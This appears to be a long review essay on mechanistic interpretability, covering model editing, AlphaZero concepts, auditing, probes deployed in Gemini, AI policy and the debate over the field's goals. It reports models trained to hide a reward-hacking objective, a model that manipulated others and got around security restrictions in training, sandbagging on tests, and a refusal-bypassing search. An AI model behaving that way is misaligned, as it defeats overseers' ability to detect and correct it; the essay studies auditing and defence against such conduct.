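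Editing is harder still, because a change to one fact should carry over to related questions. If a developer edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should recommend a hotel in Rome to a visitor who wants to stay near the tower, but it should still place the Louvre in Paris. A 2022 method called ROME made some progress on such edits. Two later studies found flaws in it, and Sharkey and colleagues concluded that the field had not yet found the right components to change. The parameter decomposition published in 2026 let researchers edit a small language model by hand, but only as a proof of concept.

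### Prediction, efficiency and interfaces

To predict what a model will do in an untested situation, researchers need an account of its mechanisms that still holds in that situation. By January 2025 they could make such predictions for a few narrow tasks. The team that described the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small used its account to construct prompts that would mislead the model. Predicting new capabilities also requires following mechanisms through training. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned modular addition and found that its internal mechanism developed gradually, even though its accuracy on new examples rose suddenly. But they already knew which mechanism to measure, and someone trying to predict an unknown capability of a language model would not have that knowledge.

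Sharkey and colleagues also list making AI systems more capable as a possible use. If a model's activations already settle the next token halfway through its layers, the system could skip the remaining layers and answer faster. This requires a reliable sign that the token is settled, but not a full explanation of how the model reached it. Developers might also improve training by finding which data led a model to learn a bad shortcut, which would require knowing how the mechanism behind the shortcut formed. Both ideas were still mainly research topics when the survey came out.

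User interfaces may need the least progress in interpretability. Probes can read a chatbot's activations to find what it has inferred about a user, such as their age or level of education. By 2024, Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the survey, and his colleagues had built a prototype dashboard that displayed such inferences and let users change them. A wrong reading could still mislead users, who have no easy way to check it.

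### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Microscope AI means studying a trained network to find out what it has learned about the world, instead of using the network directly. This can work only if the network has learned something that people don't know, researchers can find it, and people can learn it.

Chess is a good place to try, because AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing only against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that grandmasters might not know. They represented each concept as a vector in the space of the network's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a weaker line, and searched for the sparsest vector that gave the preferred line a higher score.

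The researchers first checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In the layer they used for the rest of the study, the vectors met the required conditions on 76 to 100 per cent of test cases, depending on the type of concept. Strengthening a concept's vector inside the network could also make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that concept, which suggests that the network uses these vectors.

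For the main experiment, the researchers kept only concepts that contained some information missing from human games and that another AI agent could learn from examples. They then turned these concepts into puzzles whose correct answer was AlphaZero's move. Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage had four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, or 12 or 16 puzzles per player. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct answers.

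| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The players went from 13 correct answers to 24 out of 52. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens the area around Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's calculations, and two of four new ones afterward.

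All four players improved, but the numbers are very small, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle. The final puzzles may also have been easier. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores don't show whether the players became better at chess. Schut and colleagues noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

It is also unclear how much the concept vectors contributed. The researchers used them to select the positions, but the grandmasters had to work out the common idea from the examples, without a description. Since all four received the same kind of training, the experiment can't show whether they would have learned just as much from AlphaZero's calculations in positions chosen some other way. The most useful comparison would be a player who had studied such positions. Extracting scientific knowledge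 would probably be harder, because in most sciences nobody can check a proposed answer as easily as a chess move.

### Audits for hidden problems

Of these uses, Sharkey and colleagues thought auditing and monitoring were particularly well suited to interpretability. Tests based only on a model's answers can miss problems, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities or telling users whatever matches their beliefs. Knowledge of a model's internals might also help developers attack it before release to find its weaknesses.

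Sharkey and colleagues acknowledged in their January 2025 preprint that few of the field's tools had made leading AI systems safer in practice. AI companies have since reported more uses.

That year, researchers at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in the reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, say that methods from this game informed later audits of production models. They built a similar model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and released it with the training data.

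The researchers first trained their model on invented documents that described 52 supposed flaws of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or give numbers with unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws, and finally to hide that objective. The model also exploited the flaws it had not been trained to exploit, so it had learned something more general than a set of specific behaviors. After the final stage, questioning the model almost never revealed the objective.

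The researchers then used a publicly available sparse autoencoder for the original Llama model. They examined the 20 latents that were most active at the start of the model's answers. One was active both on the invented documents and when the model exploited a flaw, whether by adding a country's population in brackets or by urging the user to vote. This is encouraging because the autoencoder was trained without the modified model or its training data.

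But Sheshadri and colleagues already knew what they were looking for. In the original model, the same latent responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor who relied on its usual label could easily have overlooked it. The researchers didn't run another auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have led a team to the hidden objective.

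Testing whether such tools help requires comparing audits with and without them. *AuditBench* (2026) allows this comparison with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigates the models with different tools, some of which inspect activations while others only vary the prompts. The difference in the agent's success measures what each tool adds. The researchers planted the behaviours, so they know when the agent has missed one.

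*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from researchers who worked on the auditing game, raises the question of how to rule out serious problems that an audit of a real model failed to find. Researchers can plant problems to estimate how often auditors succeed, but a problem that arises naturally may be harder to recognise. Even a very good audit therefore falls short of enumerative safety.

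### Interpretability in system cards

The *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes experiments with interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. As part of assessing whether the model behaved as intended, Anthropic used attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

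According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, Anthropic automatically searched records of the model's training for unusually high activity in chosen latents, above the 99th percentile. The search found episodes in which the model manipulated others strategically or got around security restrictions. In one, the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them, and a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active.

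This is a plausible use of imperfect latents, because people can read and judge the flagged records without relying on the labels. It doesn't show that the model felt guilt, since the latent was active on words such as "dishonest" and may only track language about wrongdoing. The 99th-percentile threshold is also little help in estimating how many flagged records contained a real problem, or how many problems had no matching latent.

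These examples show that a leading developer now uses circuit tracing and sparse dictionaries to examine its own models. That is progress since the preprint, but it is weaker evidence than an independent test, because Anthropic chose the methods and the examples, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without access to the models. To show that interpretability made a model safer, the company would also need to identify a problem that it found and fixed only because of these tools.

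### Probes in a deployed product

The clearest case of a tool in everyday use comes from Google DeepMind, which has deployed probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper focuses on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from legitimate requests about computer security. Bilal Chughtai, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy co-wrote both this paper and the survey.

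A developer can have a second language model read every request, but this may double the compute needed if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe needs far less compute because it scores activations that the main model has already computed in a middle layer. The system can intervene if the score is above a threshold.

Long inputs were the main difficulty. A simple probe scores each token and averages the results. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 and the other 1,980 tokens score −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe with a threshold of zero would miss the request. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring token, or the highest average in any stretch of ten tokens. These probes did better on long inputs without training on long examples, which would have raised the cost of training more than tenfold.

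In the company's tests, the best probes classified requests about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system uses the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low, and sends the rest of the requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent 8 per cent of requests to Flash, its error rate was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, though the margin of error was wide.

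Kramár and colleagues say that their probing techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and that they haven't fully solved the problems of jailbreaks and long conversations. Accuracy on the company's test sets doesn't show how much real misuse the probes have stopped.

If the company's account is right, the preprint's statement about the lack of practical tools now needs qualifying, because a leading AI product uses these probes as a safeguard and they count as mechanistic interpretability under the survey's broad definition. But the probes need very little progress on any of the four axes. They detect one kind of request from correlations in one layer of a finished model, which doesn't require splitting the network into parts or explaining how it would carry out an attack.

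The same approach works less well on other problems. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested whether probes can detect hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output predicted hallucinations about as well as the probe, or better. Steering the activations to correct the errors failed in all seven models tested. The researchers see a use for probes in systems that must act before the model produces any output, for example to block a medical answer or look up a source first. They recommend combining probes with confidence scores.

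## What does the survey say about policy, companies and public claims?

Google chose to put probes into Gemini, but Sharkey and colleagues also consider what governments could do with such tools. They note that plans for governing advanced AI rarely specify how anyone would use knowledge of a model's internals. For example, OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework commits the company to reducing biological risks but gives few details about how. One measure would be to remove the dangerous knowledge from a model, if developers had a reliable way to do it.

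### Evaluating risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models to identify and reduce systemic risks, and Sharkey and colleagues think interpretability could help them. But the article requires adversarial testing and state-of-the-art tools without mentioning interpretability, so a developer could probably comply by testing behaviour alone, unless regulators came to regard interpretability as part of the state of the art.

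Interpretability can already help with some adversarial testing. In 2024 work that the survey cites, Lin and colleagues searched for inputs that minimise a chat model's activations along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found. Evaluators can use this method to find prompts that get past the model's refusals without optimising over the whole model. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

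It is harder to tell whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that fails a chemistry exam may lack the knowledge or may be hiding it. To show that it is hiding it, the evaluator would have to find the knowledge or the mechanism that suppresses it. Researchers have mostly practised on models in which they planted the problem themselves, as in *AuditBench*.

Sharkey and colleagues also hope interpretability could reduce disagreement about which risks deserve priority. Experts dispute whether language models only reproduce patterns in text or have coherent internal models of the world, and whether training could give a system goals its developers did not intend. To settle such questions, researchers would need to find mechanisms that operate across many situations, but existing methods usually explain a single prompt or narrow task.

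### Detecting and investigating incidents

The AI Act also requires these developers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2025 with SB 53. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, says it makes the largest AI companies report the most critical safety incidents.

According to the survey, tools that read a model's activations could detect incidents as they happen, and investigators could later use interpretability to find out which parts of the input led to the failure. They would have an advantage over investigators of a nuclear accident, for example, because a developer can log every input and internal state. Even a few recorded failures could help developers build a monitor for similar ones.

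Monitoring of this type exists, for example in Gemini, but it covers only known problems, because nobody can collect training examples of an unanticipated incident. Investigation is less advanced, since attribution graphs don't give a satisfying explanation for most prompts. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field mainly studies how a model makes a single prediction, but an AI agent may cause harm over hundreds of steps.

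### Automated decisions and memorised text

Interpretability could also help people whom an automated system has turned down for a loan or a job. Sharkey and colleagues cite a right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". That wording comes from Recital 71 in the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself. Article 15, which is binding, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

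A bank that wants to provide this needs an explanation that is true of the particular decision. Suppose its model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but an attribution method that would fail Adebayo and colleagues' check attributes the rejection to her income. She might spend a year raising her income and be rejected again. A bank can avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read directly. Current methods can partially explain a large language model's decision but can't guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

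Sharkey and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools could find and remove copyrighted works that a model can repeat word for word. They quote the part about reproduction from the US Copyright Act, which defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed" and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary.

Finding memorized passages often takes no interpretability. A tester can give the model the first page of a novel and check whether it continues with the second. Access to the model's internals might reveal stored passages that such prompts fail to draw out. Removing passages is harder, because the unlearning and editing methods in the survey were not yet reliable. Removal also would not settle whether the developer was entitled to copy the novel for training.

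### Checking compliance from outside

More speculatively, Sharkey and colleagues suggest that interpretability could help verify that a company obeys domestic regulation, or that a country keeps to a future treaty on AI. Suppose a treaty banned models that can help design bioweapons. Inspectors would need enumerative safety, which is out of reach for large models. They would also have to confirm that the model they examine is the one in use, which interpretability can't do. The country being inspected might also have trained the model so that its internals look harmless.

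Inspectors would also need access to the models, which companies are reluctant to give because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, describe a partial solution called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The weights stay on a secure system, and researchers send in code that analyses or changes the model's calculations while it runs. The provider can monitor what they do and limit how much data they download. This removes one reason for companies to refuse outside access, though it doesn't make the activations easier to interpret.

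### American policy so far

David Bau and Tom McGrath, who co-wrote the survey, submitted the NDIF proposal with two colleagues in March 2025 as advice for the US government's forthcoming AI Action Plan. They called AI systems black boxes and argued that closed American models were holding back research. Their example was reasoning models, which produce a long internal monologue before they answer. Researchers were studying the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave them no access to the internals of its reasoning models.

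Bau and colleagues asked for sustained funding for projects such as NDIF, computing resources for interpretability research, and a working group on standards at NIST, the US standards agency. Bau directs NDIF and McGrath co-founded the interpretability company Goodfire, so they had an interest in the outcome, and they disclosed both roles in the submission.

The plan, published in July 2025, called for a programme to advance interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA with the National Science Foundation and a centre at NIST. This overlaps with what Bau and colleagues wanted, though that doesn't show they influenced it. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced the resulting programme on 1 June 2026 and justified it on the grounds that companies neglect national security problems with no immediate commercial use. In a report on the programme, DARPA (2026)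 also says it hopes AI companies will later invest in the same research. The NSF lists AI that is "understandable to its operators" among the programme's aims.

None of this obliges a company to explain its model. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery describes the plan's goals as nonbinding in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), and the policy database AGORA classifies the plan as applying mainly to government in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan*. Purchasing rules could put more pressure on companies without a new law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that federal agencies favour interpretable AI when they buy systems. The federation repeated this advice in its response to the plan, especially for high-stakes uses. But an agency would need a way to measure whether a product is interpretable,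 and researchers haven't agreed on one.

### The claim that the black-box problem was solved

In 2023, a UK House of Lords committee held an inquiry into large language models. It called for evidence between July and September and wanted to promote innovation while managing risks, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wrote in its evidence that advocates of AI safety guidelines often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The survey quotes the full sentence as a false claim used to lobby against regulation.

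The firm also made the claim in an open letter to President Biden in November 2023, as Lovely reports in *Lies and deception*. In December, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told a US Senate forum that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

Casado was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI. He wrote that when software is open, thousands or even millions of people can check every line for flaws. This is a good argument for ordinary code, because programmers can read it, but an open AI model is mostly billions of numbers, called weights. Anyone can download the Llama model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained to pursue a hidden objective, but nobody would discover the objective by reading its weights. Casado's argument applies to AI models only if researchers can explain what the weights do, so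 he needed the black-box problem to be solved.

Neither version of the claim names the advances. The survey plausibly takes them to be advances in mechanistic interpretability. But one of the field's most prominent results that year, by Bricken and colleagues, was about a one-layer transformer. Bau and colleagues start from the opposite premise and make a sounder case for access to models. They want researchers to be able to study models' internals because nobody understands them well enough yet.

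Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, rejected the firm's claim as "massively against the scientific consensus". According to Lovely, Casado later retracted it but still had it pinned to his Twitter timeline several months afterwards. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, adds that the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, admitted that he hadn't proofread it and that the claim was "clearly incorrect". It reports no known attempt to correct the record with either government.

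Both accounts come from critics. Lovely was attacking the firm's campaign against a California AI bill, and If Anyone Builds It is an advocacy site that warns about advanced AI. Neither the firm nor Casado responded to Lovely's request for comment. But Casado's written statement is public, so the central fact doesn't depend on either account.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the state of knowledge quite differently, writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* quotes him and accepts this as true of a network's inner workings, but objects to treating everything a model does as a mystery. For instance, when a model behaves badly after being given a story about bad behaviour, it is producing text similar to its input, a tendency that is well understood. Companies can therefore mislead the public by exaggerating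 their ignorance as well as their knowledge.

### Companies as researchers and interested parties

Sharkey and colleagues write that industry's money and research have significantly advanced interpretability. Examples include Anthropic's circuit tracing and Google DeepMind's public dictionaries. But Sharkey and colleagues also warn that companies publish more selectively than universities, often have financial conflicts of interest, and may disclose little about their work.

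Selective publication can mislead even if every published result is true. If attribution graphs give a satisfying account of one prompt in four, a company could try 40 prompts and publish the ten graphs in which its model reasons sensibly. Readers would get a much better impression of both the method and the model than the full set would justify. They could also be falsely assured that the model is safe, which the survey's conclusion lists as a risk. Companies don't always hide bad news, since Anthropic reported its success rate and Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, but outsiders can't tell what a company has left out.

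Some of the survey's authors worked at companies that benefit if policymakers think interpretability is promising. This is a reason to read its optimistic passages about governance with some care, though not to dismiss the survey. In Brice (2024), *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, Casado acknowledges that as a venture capitalist he clearly has a bias.

Legislators may have few people who can correct false claims for them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Industry witnesses can be right, and Nanda, who rebutted the claim, works for Google. But a committee that hears mainly from companies has to depend on one company to correct another's false claims.

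### Why an interpretation depends on its context

Even an honest and accurate account of a model may not tell a regulator what they need to know. Sharkey and colleagues cite Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), who emphasise that whether an interpretation is useful or correct can depend on how people develop and deploy the model. They give the example of fairness, which is hard to find by looking inside a network because the same data can support different conclusions under different definitions of fairness.

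Suppose a bank's model approves exactly the applicants who would repay a loan, who make up 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, so the model is fair if fairness means giving those people the same chance in both groups. But it approves the first group twice as often, so it is unfair if fairness means equal approval rates. Two people could agree on every detail of the model's mechanism and still disagree about whether it is fair. The gap in repayment may also result from low wages or past discrimination, and an investigator would have to look beyond the model's weights to find that out.

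Context matters for safety too. A probe may correctly detect that a user wants code to break into a network, but that user could be a criminal or a security tester hired by the network's owner. Some claims about a model, such as the claim that an attention head copies names, hold regardless of how the model is used. But regulators mostly have to decide whether a system is fair, or safe enough for a given purpose, which requires knowing about the people who use it and the people it affects.

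## Should the field aim at full understanding or at useful tools?

If a regulator mainly needs to know whether a system is fair, or safe enough for its purpose, explaining its mechanisms may be an indirect way to find out. Researchers have argued about this for years, and the survey includes both sides. Sharkey and colleagues write that the field lacks "paradigmatic clarity" because researchers disagree about which goals to pursue, how to judge success and how to define interpretability. They consider this a major reason the field has produced so few tools that make leading AI systems safer.

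### Two standards of success

The survey has two standards for a good method, and they can conflict. In its discussion of methods, the standard is whether a method divides a network at its "joints", into the units the network uses, and in its discussion of applications, it is whether a method helps someone do a job better than they could without it. A "deception" latent that misses one case in twenty is a poor account of the model's units, but it may still lead an auditor to a real problem. By contrast, the 2026 decomposition of a language model's weights brought researchers closer to the units of a complete model, but that model was too small to matter much to anyone outside the field.

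According to Sharkey and colleagues, an engineer sees little point in understanding that leads to no application. The other view is that researchers should find out what is really happening inside a model for its own sake. Sharkey and colleagues don't dismiss this view, but they write that its validity "deserves philosophical inquiry".

The sharpest objection they quote comes from Krishnan (2020). It has roughly four steps:

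1. People want to interpret algorithms for the sake of something else, such as fairness or safety.
2. They can sometimes get it by means that look nothing like an interpretation of the algorithm.
3. To call the lack of an interpretation "the problem" is therefore to mistake one possible solution for the problem itself.
4. Researchers who make this mistake will consider too few solutions.

Suppose a company's hiring model passes over qualified women. The company can compare how often the model selects equally qualified men and women, retrain it on better data and measure again. Understanding the model's mechanism might speed this up, but it isn't necessary.

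The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is more plausible for some problems than for others. The company can measure whom its model selects. But if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good behaviour on the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Even then, evaluators have other options, such as disguising their tests or limiting what the model can do. Krishnan's objection means that supporters of interpretability have to compare it with those options, though it doesn't show that interpretability is useless.

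Räuker and colleagues (2023) complained that researchers often failed to do this and compared their tools only with one another. Suppose a new sparse dictionary detects harmful requests with 80 per cent accuracy and an older one managed 70. A paper that compares only the two will report progress. But if an ordinary probe scores 95, a developer has no reason to use either dictionary. A related criticism is that the field has failed to produce competitive techniques. For this, Sharkey and colleagues also cite 2022 work led by Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, so the criticism doesn't come only from outside.

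### How the survey answers

Sharkey and colleagues accept that interpretability should be compared with other methods in every safety application. They concede that interpretability-based methods did not outperform black-box baselines at the time of writing. They first reply that a method that performs roughly as well as its rivals may soon overtake them.

Whether interpretability methods catch up with their rivals depends on how fast each improves. If an interpretability method scores 85 and gains three points a year, while its rival scores 90 and gains one, it will catch up in two and a half years. If both gain three points a year, the gap will stay at five points. Sharkey and colleagues expect interpretability to pull ahead on problems where understanding the mechanism is unusually helpful, but they don't argue that it is improving faster in general. This reply therefore depends on such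 problems existing.

Their candidate is auditing for unsafe reasoning, where they think the field's focus on mechanisms gives it a comparative advantage. This is the best available answer to Krishnan, since it contradicts her second step for one class of problems. A comparative advantage is a reason to put effort into auditing, but the field could still be bad at it and just worse at other tasks. To show that interpretability is good at auditing, researchers need audits in which it finds more than other methods do.

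The last reply is to pursue science and engineering together. In its conclusion, "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" predicts that this will bring the fastest progress. That may well be right for a field with hundreds of people, but it doesn't settle which standard should take priority when a method meets only one. Within a year, several of the survey's authors had taken sides in the disagreement.

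### Amodei's scanner

The most hopeful statement came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He didn't co-write the survey, but two people who did, Tom McGrath and Martin Wattenberg, commented on drafts of the essay. Amodei imagines an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again, much as doctors scan a patient before and after treatment. He would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

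Amodei was in a hurry because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also had an answer to Krishnan. He wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, partly because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. If he was right, there is no outcome to measure, unlike with the hiring model, and people have only theoretical arguments, which some find compelling and others laughable.

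Amodei's aim is practical, but he expects to reach it by mapping a model's features and then its circuits. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean that 3 per cent or less had been found. As evidence of practical value, he cites the auditing game in which several teams found a planted problem, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, but it doesn't show that the teams needed them. Amodei also says openly that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

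### The case against working from the bottom up

The following month, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), neither of whom co-wrote the survey, replied to this optimism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers. They argue that large networks are complex systems, in which many weak connections produce behaviour that no single part explains. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

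They also argue that a leading model is too large for a short explanation to capture fully. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a compression of about a billion to one. If so short a description captured what the model does, they suggest, nobody would have needed such a large model. Any short explanation will therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

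This is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but few researchers hope to do that. A long explanation can still be useful, just as an engineer can use an aircraft manual of thousands of pages by reading only the ones that concern the fault. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because even for the tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, the shorter proofs left many inputs without any guarantee.

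They also point to the field's track record, which they describe as more than a decade of excitement with "roughly nonexistent" returns. Besides the failures of saliency maps and of labels for BERT's neurons, they cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to handle one task, but the components did worse when its format changed slightly.

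Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Saliency maps belong to an older line of work that the survey places outside mechanistic interpretability, and Wattenberg, who co-wrote the survey, helped expose the problem with BERT. The newsletter version of the essay says that Google DeepMind had lowered the priority of mechanistic interpretability, while the website version says, more accurately, that it had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders.

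Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, a top-down approach that involves finding meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and using those patterns to control a model. They describe it as their own work, so they have a stake in the comparison. They report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack. But the survey counts steering with such patterns as a product of mechanistic interpretability. Under that broad definition, much of what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend is already part of the field, and what they object to is the search for neurons and circuits.

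*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers the general complaint that interpretability has led to no major innovations. It lists several, beginning with a 2013 attribution method that Zeiler and Fergus used to find a better image classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for another type of language model. These are real returns, so calling them "nonexistent" is too strong. But most of them made models more capable, while Hendrycks and Hiscott are mainly concerned with safety. It is also inconsistent to exclude saliency maps from the field's failures but count an attribution method among its successes.

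Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* replies more directly to the claim that networks are too complex to explain, pointing out that researchers keep finding interpretable circuits and elegant patterns in how models handle information. The company believes it can engineer leading AI systems that people understand, but is less sure that this will happen before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Goodfire, where several of the survey's authors work, sells interpretability, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

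### Why Nanda turned to simpler tools

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the survey, reached a more moderate conclusion in May 2025. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that superposition and the errors of the best tools prevent anyone from drawing very confident conclusions from a model's internals, even if the model can't deliberately hide its thoughts. For example, a dictionary that captures four fifths of a model's activity could miss signs of deception in the remaining fifth.

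Nanda doesn't think these problems are fundamentally easier than those of testing behaviour, especially since testers can also monitor or edit a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He wants interpretability to be one of several safeguards. How much this helps depends on how independently the safeguards fail. If three checks each miss 20 per cent of deceptive models, and their errors are unrelated, fewer than 1 per cent of those models will get past all three. But if all three miss the models that are best at hiding, the second and third checks add little.

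In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works. He also wants researchers to do what he calls model biology, which means studying worrying behaviour in real systems to judge whether it is cause for concern.

His team at Google DeepMind set out the wider position in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists eight authors for it, and three of them, Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, also co-wrote the survey. The team writes that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. It now tries to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choosing those where it has a comparative advantage. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which resemble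 the problems they expect to face later.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, illustrates the pragmatic approach with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In that work, simple activation steering worked better than complex methods. A team committed to reverse engineering might have started with a complex method and never learned that it was unnecessary.

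The pragmatic team has in effect accepted most of what Krishnan and Räuker et al. asked for. It starts from the problem, and its proposed scope includes much work that isn't mechanistic interpretability. But it still studies model internals, its members' speciality.

A forum review, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, describes the team as sceptical of basic science without clear milestones, and links this to the team's emphasis on short timelines. Powerful AI that arrives soon will probably resemble current models, which makes them good proxies for it. But if it arrives in twenty years with a different design, a tool tuned to today's models may be useless, while a general theory might still hold.

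Planning research by its expected impact could also exclude the most valuable discoveries. Newton could hardly have listed the uses of mechanics before he had worked it out. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* notes that ambitious work might one day guarantee that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks whether pragmatic work can do more than strengthen existing strategies. Judging from his May post, Nanda would answer that strengthening them is worthwhile even if it helps only with systems short of superintelligence.

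### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who didn't co-write the survey, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He was giving his own opinion, not his team's. Nanda and three other co-authors of the survey, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Jesse Hoogland and Jack Lindsey, commented on a draft.

Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour. He compares it to using a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program as it runs and often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Without one, they can print a few values, guess what went wrong and try again, but they learn only a little each time. His other reason for seeking understanding is that future systems will probably be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method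 works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

He argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious research. In one test, they use only a written explanation of a feature, such as "Arabic text", to predict how active the feature should be. They then replace the real activations with these predictions and check whether the model still works as well. Another test is causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

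Gao admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of these tests that anyone can think of. Researchers therefore use weaker tests and gradually make them stricter. This creates a bad incentive, because a circuit that passes a stricter test looks no more impressive in a paper than an older circuit that passed an easier test. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

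As evidence of progress, he compares two circuits. The 2022 circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John" has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. In the specially trained sparse models that his team studied, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The newer circuits also pass a slightly harder test. Researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages over all of the model's training text, while earlier work used averages over prompts for the same task. Averages from the same task can supply information that the circuit lacks.

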